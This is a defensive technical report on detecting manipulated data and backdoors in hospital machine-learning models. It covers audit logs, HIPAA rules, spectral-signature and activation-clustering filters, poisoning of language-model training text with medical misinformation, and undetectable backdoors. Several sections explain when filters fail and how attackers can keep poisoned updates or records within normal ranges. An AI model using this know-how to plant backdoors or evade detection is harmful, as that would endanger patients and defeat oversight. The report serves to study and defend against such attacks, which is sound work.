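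Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) is a standard for exchanging health records between systems. The US health IT office, ONC, intends to make FHIR the focus of its certification programme for record software, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). FHIR has separate formats for two kinds of evidence. A Provenance entry identifies a version of a piece of data, who or what produced it, when, and from which source, and it can carry a digital signature. An AuditEvent entry describes an event in a computer system, such as when an account opens, changes or deletes a record.

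Suppose a nurse records a blood pressure of 142 and an analyst later changes it to 112. A Provenance entry should link the new version to the old one and name the analyst. An AuditEvent should show the analyst's account updating the record at the same time. The program that makes a change usually writes the Provenance entry, while the system that receives the change often writes the AuditEvent. A manipulator may therefore have to falsify entries in two places, and an investigator can look for changes that appear in only one. A missing entry is weak evidence of manipulation by itself, because many systems do not produce both.

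| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash from the moment of capture | The file has not changed since then | Whether the content was true, and who changed a file that no longer matches |
| Digital signature | The file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it | Whether the signer had the facts right, and whether someone else used the key |
| FHIR Provenance | The stated author, time and source of a version | Whether the statement is accurate |
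| FHIR AuditEvent | Which account did what, and when | Who was using the account, and why |

None of these checks can establish that an authorised person entered accurate information. If a nurse records 36.0 °C without using a thermometer, the entry is false, and a signature would only guarantee that nobody had altered it since. If a radiographer scans the wrong patient, the image still carries a valid signature. In the Dutch department where staff shared login details, the signature might name the wrong person.

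A hospital can narrow this gap by signing data closer to the patient. If blood pressure machines signed and sent their own readings, anyone falsifying a reading would have to interfere with the machine or the measurement. When staff count breaths by hand, however, there is no original record to compare with the entry.

### Access logs and the HIPAA Security Rule

An access log records which account opened or changed a record, when, and often from which workstation. If it also keeps the old and new values, an investigator can see what the record contained before a suspicious change. For a clinical model, the systems that hold the stored values and the settings that match each field to an input also need logs, because someone could change either one outside the patient record system.

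In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information. Hospitals must give each user a unique identity and review their logs regularly, though the rule does not say how often. They must also have policies to protect patient information from improper alteration. An "addressable" provision covers electronic methods, such as a hash or signature, for confirming that nobody has altered the information without authorisation. A hospital that considers such a method unreasonable in its circumstances may document the reasons and use an equivalent measure where one is reasonable.

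The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025. According to Higgins and Hafkey's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, it would require organisations, among other things, to audit their compliance and test their defences against intrusion at least once a year, and to scan for vulnerabilities every six months. These would be the first changes to the rule since 2013.

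HHS has not finalised the proposal. It moved the target date from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026). The law firm suspects that only the less controversial parts will survive. Agencies use the long-term category when they expect no regulatory action within 12 months, according to LeadingAge. In November 2026 the EHR Association, the trade group for record software companies, still described the rule as delayed until at least July 2027. It also objected, in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), that the draft calls for "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The existing rule remains in effect in the meantime, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*. Even the stricter proposed rule would mainly test whether a hospital has its safeguards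 in place, so an annual compliance audit would not normally reveal that someone had typed a false breathing rate.

US certification of record software has also come close to losing its logging requirements. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists plans to remove the criteria on auditable events, tamper-resistance and audit reports. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* describes the privacy and security criteria as a baseline check that certified products can, for example, keep audit logs. The final rule, issued in October 2026, removed 14 criteria and revised seven, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). The rule kept every privacy and security requirement, according to Gayed's investor newsletter, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (2026). Certification is voluntary for software companies and concerns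 what the software can record, so the hospital still has to read the logs.

Logs need protection too, since an administrator who can edit them can remove the evidence. One safeguard is to link the entries with hashes:

*H*(this entry) = hash[this entry, *H*(previous entry)]

If someone alters entry 500 in the log, its hash changes, and so does every later one. The hospital can send the latest hash to an outside party each day. An administrator could rewrite the log and recalculate the chain, but the new hashes would not match the ones the outside party holds.

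### What unusual access can and cannot reveal

Unusual-access analysis compares each account's activity with its own past activity and with that of similar colleagues. It works well for catching people who open records they have no reason to see, such as a clerk who opens a celebrity's file. It can also detect an analyst who edits old diagnoses at night, or an engineer who changes a data feed without a work order. A nurse who falsifies the heart rate of a patient on their own ward is much harder to detect, because caring for that patient requires opening the record and entering a heart rate.

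Hospital routines add to the difficulty. In *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven, a Belgian university, about how hospitals relax security to avoid delaying care. Ward workstations stay logged in all shift, so several people may act under one name. Hospitals also allow "break-glass" access, in which a clinician can open any record in an emergency and the hospital checks the reason afterwards, so unusual access is a normal part of emergency work.

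Outside intruders exploit the same weakness. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 hacking groups, malicious programs and campaigns that had targeted health care. Twelve of them used valid accounts, which an insider already has, so their log entries looked the same as legitimate activity. Five documented campaigns lasted an average of 517 days, so a hospital that deletes its logs after a year could lose the record of how an intrusion began.

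A slow manipulator can stay within the normal range for a long time. Suppose a nurse enters 1,000 breathing rates a month and corrects 5% of them for honest reasons. Ten additional false corrections a month would raise the count from 50 to 60, a *z* of only 1.5. Over a year, the count would rise from 600 to 720 and *z* would reach 5, but this assumes that every honest nurse has the same underlying rate. If honest rates commonly range from 4% to 6%, this nurse's 6% is still normal. If the nurse enters the false value the first time, there is no correction to count. Comparing the entries with other patients' might reveal an odd pattern, though privacy rules can limit such comparisons.

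Logs become more useful once another check has found false data. Suppose a second nurse remeasures a random sample of patients and finds 30 recent entries that cannot be right. If 24 of them came from an account that normally produces 5% of the ward's entries, when only one or two would be expected by chance, an investigator would start with that account. They would then find out who was using it and whether that person's usual equipment was faulty.

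## Screening retraining data and testing each new version

A false entry that hashes and logs do not expose can still reach the archive, and the next version of the model may learn from it. An update is a good time to catch the entry, because the hospital decides when to update. Suppose the hospital retrains the ward model every three months. Each time, staff can freeze the new data, screen them, train on them, compare the new version with earlier ones, and then either release it or go back to an older one.

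### Freezing the data

Staff freeze the data by copying them to a store that nobody who supplies or edits records can change, and they keep a hash of the copy. Goh and colleagues recommend documenting the source systems, the period the records cover, and any selection or quality filters. The hospital should also keep the training code, the settings and the random numbers used in training, so that someone else can repeat the training. If an investigator later finds that one account entered false labels from February onwards, the frozen copies and training documentation will show every version that was trained on those labels.

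For language models, Goh and colleagues propose two checks before clinical use. First, the hospital's IT security team verifies the developer's account of where the data came from. Then the team tests for backdoors while a clinical committee oversees performance tests. They recommend escalating any model that fails, because a fault that got past the earlier checks may be the work of a skilled attacker. Suspicious records should also be escalated, because a hospital that quietly deletes them loses evidence about who entered them.

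### Spectral signatures

The two best-known filters for backdoors need a neural network already trained on the suspect data, so the hospital trains a trial version that it never uses on patients.

A trigger is a strong clue to the planted label, so training tends to amplify it in the network's internal description of each record. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to find poisoned records:

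1. Train the trial network on all the data.
2. For each label, collect the network's internal descriptions of the records with that label. Each description is a list of numbers, *h*.
3. Calculate their average, *m*, and find the direction, *d*, in which they vary most.
4. Give each record the score [(*h* − *m*) · *d*]², which is its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the records with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch.

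Suppose 100 records have the same label and five are poisoned. Along direction *d*, the clean records average 0 and the poisoned ones average 12, so the overall average is 0.6. Each record's score is its squared distance from that overall average, so a poisoned record at 12 scores 11.4², or about 130, while a clean record at 0 scores 0.36.

The method's guarantee holds if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction. With σ = 1, the averages must be about 11 apart when 5% of the records are poisoned and about 24 apart when 1% are. The guarantee is therefore harder to meet when a smaller share of records is poisoned, though the filter may still work at shorter distances.

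Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. After training on data that included 250 poisoned images, the network gave the planted label to about 90% of test images with the trigger. After filtering and retraining, its error rate on these test images was within one percentage point of a clean network's.

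The user must guess the maximum number of poisoned records, and the filter removes one and a half times that number from every label. If the guess were 250, the filter would remove 375 photographs from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 of the 50,000. At least 3,500 of those removed would be clean if no more than 250 were poisoned. In a hospital, some of the highest-scoring records could come from patients with rare diseases, so having someone review them would be safer than deleting them automatically.

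### Activation clustering

In one test in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) put a sticky note on images of stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs. The network gave these images the same label as real speed limit signs, but for a different reason, and the difference was visible in its last internal layer.

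Their method also takes one label at a time. It compresses the internal descriptions to a few numbers each and splits them into two clusters with an algorithm called *k*-means. This algorithm always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the user still has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. Chen and colleagues suggest three ways to do this:

- **Size.** Clean data tend to split roughly in half. If one cluster is much smaller, it may be poisoned.
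- **Fit.** A standard measure of how well two clusters describe the data should be low for clean data and higher for poisoned data.
- **Retraining without the cluster.** If a new network, trained without the suspect images, classifies most of them as stop signs, their speed limit labels are probably false.

The third check takes the most computing, but a hospital could apply the same idea to people as well as clusters. It could retrain the ward model without the records from one account or clinic and see whether the new version disagrees with that source's labels.

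### The September 2026 test on chest X-rays

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) combined the two filters into a score that gave equal weight to an image's spectral rank within its label and to whether clustering had flagged it. Clustering flagged the smaller cluster only if it contained no more than 35% of the images with that label. Tamang tested the filters on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of 4,708 training X-rays reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. The trigger was a small white square in one corner. Tamang poisoned 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the images and ran each test five times.

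| Images | Share poisoned | Success of the backdoor | AUROC, spectral filter | Poisoned images flagged by clustering | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 94.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100.0% | 89.4% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Photographs | 1% | 91.7% | 93.4% | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| Photographs | 5% | 96.5% | 81.1% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
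| Photographs | 10% | 97.2% | 54.5% | 0.0% | 54.5% |

Clustering raised no false alarms on clean X-rays in any run. On clean photographs, it raised none in three runs, but in the other two it wrongly flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images, which Tamang could not explain.

Both filters failed when 10% of the photographs were poisoned. All 5,000 poisoned images had the same label, which already had 5,000 clean images, so half of the images with that label were poisoned. This is probably why clustering flagged nothing, since both clusters may have been too large to meet the 35% limit. Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral filter failed, but the way the score is calculated may be the reason. If 50 of the 100 records in the earlier example were poisoned, the overall average would be 6, and clean and poisoned records would both typically score 36.

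As with the running average, the effect of false records depends on their share of the group, which here means all records with the same label. A few hundred false records could make up half of the records for a rare diagnosis.

The good results on X-rays came from tests with a crude trigger and an attacker who did not try to evade the filters. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), a survey, notes that poisoned and clean images can be poorly separated when the trigger is subtler. More fundamentally, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. For example, X-rays from a portable machine might carry a small mark, and its patients might be sicker because they cannot walk to the radiology department. A network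 could learn to associate the mark with disease just as it would learn a trigger. Someone who knows the hospital has to judge whether the mark is a natural feature or a backdoor.

### Medical misinformation in training text

Filters like these are harder to apply to the huge text collections used to train language models, which Goh and colleagues consider impractical for experts to read in full. In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues showed that a small amount of false text can cause harm. They added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content in the model's answers by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. TechSpot instead reports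 the share of answers containing incorrect information, which was more than 7% at the same level of poisoning. The poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical topics that the false articles did not cover.

NYU Langone, where some of the researchers work, reports that the most popular public benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. Goh and colleagues note that early medical benchmarks mostly use exam-style questions, which test recall. They expect flawed logic to show up more readily in complex cases, such as planning treatment in several steps. This is plausible, but they do not report testing it on poisoned models.

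Alber and colleagues proposed a filter that checks the medical statements in the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, the filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content. That figure does not measure how many correct statements the filter would also flag. Such a filter could also pass a statement that is true in general but wrong for the patient, such as one recommending penicillin to someone allergic to it.

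### A test set that data suppliers cannot touch

A hospital can test each version better on cases from its own patients than on a public benchmark. It needs a sequestered test set, a group of cases that nobody who supplies training data can see or change. As with outcome checks, someone outside the training team should choose the cases and obtain the labels. Developers then submit a model and receive only the test results.

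Sequestering the test set protects records only after they enter it. If a nurse has been entering false breathing rates, some of those rates may be in the test set too. The hospital can reduce this risk by including cases from before the retraining period or from another hospital. The test will still miss a backdoor unless the test set contains its trigger.

A test set also becomes less reliable over time, because patients and treatments change and developers who repeatedly receive results can gradually tune their models to the test. To avoid this, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) tests each update on newly collected data. But new data may contain recent manipulation, so a hospital has reason to use both old and new test data.

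### Comparing versions case by case

Suppose the test set includes 400 patients who deteriorated. The version in use flags 300 of them and the new version flags 296, so sensitivity has fallen from 75% to 74%, which looks harmless.

Looking at individual patients reveals more. Version N misses 24 patients whom N−1 flagged and flags 20 whom N−1 missed. If nothing but chance separates the versions, these two numbers should be similar. The hospital can calculate

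*z* = (lost − gained) / √(lost + gained)

which gives 4/√44, or 0.6. But suppose 40 of the 400 patients were on dialysis. In this group, version N misses 15 patients whom N−1 flagged and gains only one. Sensitivity for dialysis patients has fallen from 30/40 to 16/40, and *z* is 14/√16, or 3.5. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven, in either direction, about once in 1,900 comparisons.

This comparison is powerful because both versions score the same patients, so differences between patients cancel out. In the earlier monitoring example, it took about eight months to notice that the flag rate in a small group had halved. Here the hospital can tell before release whether the new version would cause such a drop, if it already has labels for enough patients in the group.

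When outcomes are unknown, the hospital can still run version N alongside N−1 on current patients, without using N's output in care, and ask clinicians to review the cases on which the two versions disagree. If most of these cases involve one ward or one kind of patient, the hospital can check the training records for that ward or patient group before it releases the update.

### How small losses accumulate

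Comparing version N only with version N−1 has the same weakness as a moving reference. Suppose the hospital accepts any update that lowers sensitivity by no more than two percentage points. Six updates that each use the full allowance would all pass, and together they would lower sensitivity from 80% to 68%. If the hospital compared each version with the original, it would reject the second update, which would bring sensitivity down to 76%.

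Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. Feng and colleagues simulated it for medical software with an allowance of five points. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients the model correctly leaves unflagged) and 1.25 points better on the other. The drop alternated between the two measures, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. A rule that compared each version only with the last approved one let both measures become much worse than at the start.

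Keeping the original version for comparison solves only part of the problem. In a second simulation, the proposed versions first improved and then alternately declined and recovered. A rule that compared them only with the original performed worst, because a version could lose every gain made since the original and still pass. Comparing each update with every approved version controlled the problem in the first simulation without blocking many useful updates, so a hospital should keep the original and every later approved version in working order.

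These simulations assumed that the patient population stayed the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such guarantees fail when the population changes. The original model may then become a poor standard for judging new versions. Suppose its sensitivity falls from 80% to 72% because treatment has changed, and a poisoned new version reaches 74%. The new version looks like an improvement, although one trained on clean data might have reached 80%.

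### Releasing a version or rolling it back

If version N passes, the hospital can release it to one ward first and keep version N−1 ready to replace it. Some manufacturers must also follow a predetermined change control plan at this stage.

When a hospital finds manipulation after releasing a new version of a model, the previous version may also be unsafe. Suppose false records began to arrive in February and the hospital retrained in March, June and September. If it went back from the September version to the June one, it would still be using a model trained on four months of false records. The hospital has to return to the version from the previous December and exclude the false records from the archive before it retrains.

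### MEDLEY and disagreement among different models

If every stored version has learned from poisoned data, comparing them may reveal little. Another option is to compare models with different designs, training data and vendors. *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025) describes a diagnostic aid that uses such models, the Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity (MEDLEY). Most systems that combine several models merge their outputs into one answer, but MEDLEY also shows clinicians the minority answers and what each model learned from. Its demonstration version ran more than 30 language models on invented cases, and agreement across 12 of these cases ranged from 48% to 95%.

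In 2026, Abtahi and colleagues proposed using MEDLEY to detect poisoning. For a radiology model, the hospital would run the current version alongside the two previous versions and models from other vendors. It would first measure how often their outputs normally disagree, then look for a rise in disagreement that affects one group of patients, begins suddenly or is concentrated in certain decisions. A difference between one vendor's model and the rest suggests a fault in that model. If all the current models agree but differ from older versions, medical practice has probably changed.

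Abtahi and colleagues call all of these configurations theoretical and unvalidated, and they have not assessed the cost, the number of alerts or the rate of false alarms. A rough calculation suggests the idea might work if the manipulation is concentrated in a small group of scans and disagreements are counted for that group. Suppose the models normally disagree on 400 of 10,000 scans a month, or 4%. If manipulation adds 20 disagreements, the total rises by about one standard deviation, which nobody would notice. But if all 20 fall in a group of 500 scans, that group's disagreements double from 20 to 40, a rise of about 4.6 standard deviations.

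Slow manipulation would be harder to catch because it has no sudden start, and versions N, N−1 and N−2 may all have been trained on some of the false data. The models from other vendors are then the more useful comparison, unless they were also trained on the hospital's records.

### When hospitals share updates but not data

In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends the resulting model updates to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the updates into a shared model and sends it back for another round. The patient records never leave the hospital, so the coordinator cannot screen them.

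Robust aggregation limits the effect of extreme updates. Suppose five hospitals propose changes to one parameter of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 9. The average is 2.6, but the median is 1.0, so using the median prevents the 9 from distorting the result. A malicious hospital that sent 1.1 would not stand out. Abtahi and colleagues note that attackers can keep their updates within the normal range, and they consider robust aggregation inadequate against sophisticated attacks. They still recommend it as the primary defence for federated learning, backed by checks for unusual updates. Robust aggregation can also penalise honest hospitals. A children's hospital, for example, may send unusual updates simply because its patients are children.

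Poisoned records are easier to find before they leave the hospital. Abtahi and colleagues imagine 50 hospitals with 20,000 records each, one of which has 250 poisoned records. These make up 0.025% of all the data but about 1.25% of that hospital's own. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) proposes that each participant screen its own data for spectral signatures. This could catch records poisoned by a dishonest employee at an honest hospital, but the coordinator still has to trust each hospital to run the filter and report the result accurately.

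### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. They considered a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a model. The company returns a normal-looking model and keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any input to get whatever output it wants.

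Their first construction works with any model and uses digital signatures. The company adds a hidden check to the model that changes the output when fine details of the input contain a valid signature. Otherwise, the model behaves as before. A customer who can run the model but not inspect it would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the change.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read all the model's parameters and training data. The company uses the correct data and the correct algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. For any efficient test *T*, the difference

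|P(*T* flags the backdoored model) − P(*T* flags an honest model)|

is too small to be useful. "Efficient" means that the test's running time does not explode as the model grows. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, similar to those behind some modern encryption, are too hard for any efficient algorithm. It covers only certain simple types of model, including networks with one hidden layer.

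A hospital therefore cannot rely on inspection to prove that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor. But the theorem applies to someone who controls the training, and a nurse or data analyst can usually change only the records. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning the data alone would probably leave detectable traces, because of results like those of Tran and colleagues.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit on attackers. If a model learns the rule for the trigger only from the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. However, a hospital would first need examples of inputs with and without the trigger, which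 it may not have until after an incident.

The theorem also does not cover a model that has become worse for some patients. Ordinary data must almost never activate an undetectable backdoor, or accuracy tests would reveal it. If a poisoned model misses cancers in one group of patients, outcome checks can still find the problem. To use an undetectable backdoor, someone has to alter a patient's data at the time of the prediction, and a hash or signature made when the data was captured can expose that change.

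Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that defenders can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without finding it, but this depends on mathematical properties of the true answers, which a medical diagnosis may not have. Further training is less dependable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that signature-based backdoors can survive it, and Goh and colleagues cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors in language models persisted through standard safety training.

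A more direct defence is to control the training. A supplier could prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers chosen by the hospital, though the proof would take far more computing than the training itself. If the hospital trains the model itself, a second team could repeat the training on the frozen data with its own random numbers and put that version into use. This would remove any backdoor that depended on the first team's random numbers.

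## Telling deliberate manipulation from ordinary drift

Suppose the CUSUM chart for the ward model raises an alert in month 7. The flag rate has fallen from 10% to 8.6%, too steadily to attribute to chance, but nobody knows why. Patients may be healthier, a sensor may be faulty, or someone may be altering records.

The alert may not mean that the model has become less accurate. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) ran five standard shift detectors on several datasets, including one on the readmission of patients with diabetes. All five distinguished the new data from the old with an AUROC of at least 90%, but accuracy had fallen by less than 4.84 percentage points, the study's cut-off for harm.

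The data may not show whether a change was deliberate. *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* notes that a faulty sensor can resemble an attack and that an attacker can disguise manipulation as natural drift.

### Drift that depends on the model

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, argue that adversarial drift, unlike natural drift, depends on the model in use. If a hospital switched to a model with different inputs, a manipulator would have to alter different data, but the hospital's scanners would age as before.

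They studied attackers who try out inputs on a model, watch its answers and learn what gets past it. Such a person can learn only about inputs that affect the answers. Their method, Predict-Detect, exploits this:

1. Rank the inputs by how informative they are, and deal them alternately into two sets.
2. Train one model on each set. The prediction model makes the decisions, and the detection model stays hidden.
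3. Measure how often the two models normally disagree.
4. Give an alert if the disagreement moves more than three standard deviations from normal.
5. Obtain the true answers for several hundred recent cases, and retrain both models if accuracy has fallen.

In a hospital, the prediction model might use vital signs while the hidden model uses laboratory results. If someone lowered the recorded breathing rates, only the prediction model's scores would fall, and the two models would disagree more often.

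Sethi and Kantardzic tested Predict-Detect on four datasets: synthetic data, mouse movements by people and bots, features of phishing websites, and the digits 0 and 8. In each simulation, the attack began halfway through a stream of 20,000 cases. Without updates, the model classified 69% to 74% of the stream correctly. Predict-Detect detected every attack and, with retraining, raised accuracy to 85% to 97%, using true labels for at most 5% of cases. An earlier method by the same researchers, which detects a rise in low-confidence classifications, missed all four attacks because the simulated attacker avoided such cases.

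The simulations drew all their honest cases from one fixed pool, so the honest data never drifted. They show that Predict-Detect can notice an attack, but not whether it can tell an attack from natural drift. At the Mayo Clinic, a new laboratory code made troponin results disappear from a model's inputs. A similar change could make a hidden model disagree with the prediction model even without an attack.

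A drawback of the method is that it hides useful inputs from the prediction model. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend hiding 25% to 50% of the important ones. Hiding only 10% caused extra false alarms on two of the four datasets. A clinical model without a quarter of its best inputs might miss patients it would otherwise have flagged.

Their main argument is also weaker in hospitals, where honest staff react to the model too. Nurses remeasure patients whose scores look wrong, and doctors treat patients whom the model flags. If the hospital changed models, so would these reactions change. Drift that depends on the model therefore suggests that people are responding to it, whether through manipulation or ordinary care.

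### A detector meant to resist poisoning

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of poisoning attack on models that keep learning from new data. In instance-based poisoning, an attacker corrupts individual records, for example by changing their labels. This does not usually look like drift, but it can stop a model from adapting properly to a real change. In concept-based poisoning, the false records form a consistent pattern, such as invented patients with similar symptoms and the same wrong diagnosis. A drift detector may mistake this pattern for a real change and cause the model to learn it.

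Their detector is a small neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. It learns a compressed description of recent records and reconstructs each new record from it. The reconstruction error stays low while new records resemble old ones. The detector tracks the trend in this error over batches of 25 to 100 records, and reports drift when the trend in one batch no longer helps to predict the trend in the next.

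Because the detector learns from the data, poisoned records could corrupt it too. Korycki and Krawczyk added two protections. One limits how much extreme records can change the network, and the other estimates the noise in each input and switches off inputs that appear corrupted. The first helped more against instance-based poisoning, and the second helped more against concept-based poisoning.

They compared it with five existing detectors on 12 data streams, six artificial and six real, on subjects such as particle physics and network intrusion. They simulated instance-based poisoning by giving 5% to 25% of the records a random wrong label, and concept-based poisoning by inserting between 10 and 100 groups of 250 invented records. Each detector triggered retraining of the same type of classifier.

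With the new detector, the classifier's accuracy never fell sharply under instance-based poisoning, even when a quarter of the labels were false. Accuracy often fell close to chance with the existing detectors, and dropped below it under the heaviest concept-based poisoning. The new detector also did better when only 5% to 30% of the records had labels, which is closer to a hospital's situation. Korycki and Krawczyk summarise the results with a score for lost accuracy. By their formula, a perfect detector would score zero, yet they treat higher scores as better, so it is safer to rely on the accuracy figures.

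These tests measured how accurate the classifier remained, but not whether the detector could identify which changes were hostile. Random wrong labels also resemble careless record-keeping more than a planned attack.

Korycki and Krawczyk's design assumes that real drift becomes more prominent over time, while attacks come and go and make up a small part of the data. This assumption is a more serious problem for detecting slow manipulation. Someone who alters a few more records each month produces a change that keeps growing, so it looks like real drift by this standard.

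### Tests on clinical data

No published study seems to have tested either method on hospital data. The term "adversarial drift" can mislead anyone searching for one. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), for instance, is a clinical paper about preparing a model for the worst natural drift it might plausibly face, not for an attack.

The closest clinical work is probably by Afdideh and colleagues, who tested a drift score on sepsis records from two hospitals. The score separated the hospitals with an AUROC of 82% in batches of 25 patients, and perfectly in batches of 100 or more. At the alert threshold chosen in advance, however, it detected 11% of the other hospital's batches of 200 patients and all of its batches of 500, with no false alarms.

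The difference between the hospitals was natural, so this test did not involve telling natural drift from manipulation. Two artificial changes in the same study suggest that doing so would be hard. They could not be told apart by the drift score alone, which reached its maximum of 1.0 both when the researchers rescaled the inputs of 100 patients, as a unit error might, and when they corrupted the inputs and labels of 25,000.

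Statistics can separate a hostile change from a harmless one if the attack leaves a distinctive trace. *USAD* (2026) compared ordinary photographs from a newer collection with photographs that a standard attack had altered. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary batches, each of its two measures detected more than 99.5% of the altered ones. The attack caused a larger shift than the newer collection did, and altered pixels have statistical properties that ordinary photographs lack. A false breathing rate of 16 breaths a minute has no such properties, because thousands of patients breathe at that rate.

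### Why most flagged alerts are innocent

Even a good test for manipulation will mostly flag innocent alerts if manipulation is rare. Suppose one drift alert in 200 is due to manipulation, and a test flags 80% of manipulations and 5% of natural drifts. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured them for clinical models. Of 10,000 alerts, 50 come from manipulation, and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags about 498 of the 9,950 natural drifts. The chance that a flagged alert is due to manipulation is therefore

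40 / (40 + 498) = 7.4%

The probability that an alert came from manipulation, given the evidence, depends heavily on the share of all alerts that manipulation causes. It would be 1.6% if that share were one in 1,000, and 46% if it were one in 20. A hospital cannot easily estimate the share from its own alerts, because with 12 alerts a year and a share of one in 200, it would see one manipulation about every 17 years.

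Further evidence is easier to add using odds. The starting odds of manipulation are 1 to 199. A flag is 16 times as likely under manipulation as under natural drift (80% divided by 5%), so the odds become 16 to 199. If investigators then find a sign that is ten times as likely under manipulation, the odds rise to 160 to 199, or a 45% chance. Another sign, five times as likely under manipulation, would raise the chance to 80%.

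This multiplication works only if the signs are independent. Suppose the change affects one ward and began the week a new nurse started there. If the nurse counts breaths differently from colleagues, that habit explains both the place and the date, so multiplying the odds for each would count the same evidence twice.

### Signs of intent

Five kinds of evidence can make manipulation more likely, but each has an innocent explanation.

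| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The change affects one user, device or site | New equipment, different patients, or one person's way of measuring | Whether it persists when another person or device takes the measurement |
| It began when someone gained access or software changed | Staff rotations and updates often fall on the same dates | Whether it stops when the access ends, and whether similar dates passed without a change |
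| The record disagrees with an independent source | Typing errors, or a patient whose condition changed between measurements | Whether the errors favour one direction and one kind of patient |
| Someone benefits | Almost any change in a hospital benefits someone | Whether that person could have altered the data |
| Cases cluster just below or above a decision threshold | Staff remeasure borderline patients, or round values | Whether the repeat measurements are in the record and agree with an independent source |

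The easiest thing to establish is often whether a change is local. By month 7, the ward model flags 172 patients a month instead of 200. Suppose flags on one ward, which has 400 of the 2,000 patients, have fallen from 40 to 16, a drop of four standard deviations, while flags on all the other wards together have fallen from 160 to 156. A new blood pressure machine on that ward could produce this pattern, but healthier patients across the whole hospital would not.

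The direction of errors can help separate a fault from manipulation. If a second nurse remeasures patients and finds 30 wrong entries, honest slips should be too high about as often as too low. If 26 of the 30 make the patient look healthier, chance is an unlikely explanation. A badly calibrated machine could cause the same pattern, but it should affect every patient measured with it. If the errors occur only in patients who would otherwise have triggered an alert, a faulty machine is a much less plausible explanation.

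Clustering near a threshold is harder to interpret. Suppose 100 patients have scores very close to the alert threshold, with 70 just below it and 30 just above. This is four standard deviations from the expected even split. But if nurses remeasure only the patients just above the threshold, some of the second readings will be lower by chance and move those patients below it, while few patients will move the other way. Moving the threshold would not distinguish honest remeasurement from manipulation, because both would produce clustering at the new threshold.

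Motive is most useful for deciding where to look. Abtahi and colleagues list possible aims including financial gain, damage to a rival health system and harm to a particular group of patients. In practice, a lower flag rate may bring a unit funding, spare tired ward staff some alarms or help a vendor keep a contract, so most of the hospital could have gained from it.

Manipulation can also leave none of the local signs, so a change spread across many sites could still be deliberate. In a hypothetical scenario from Abtahi and colleagues, several hundred people pose as patients at many clinics and give false histories, which honest staff then record. No user or device stands out, and the access logs are accurate. Abtahi and colleagues have low confidence in this scenario and say it has no precedent.

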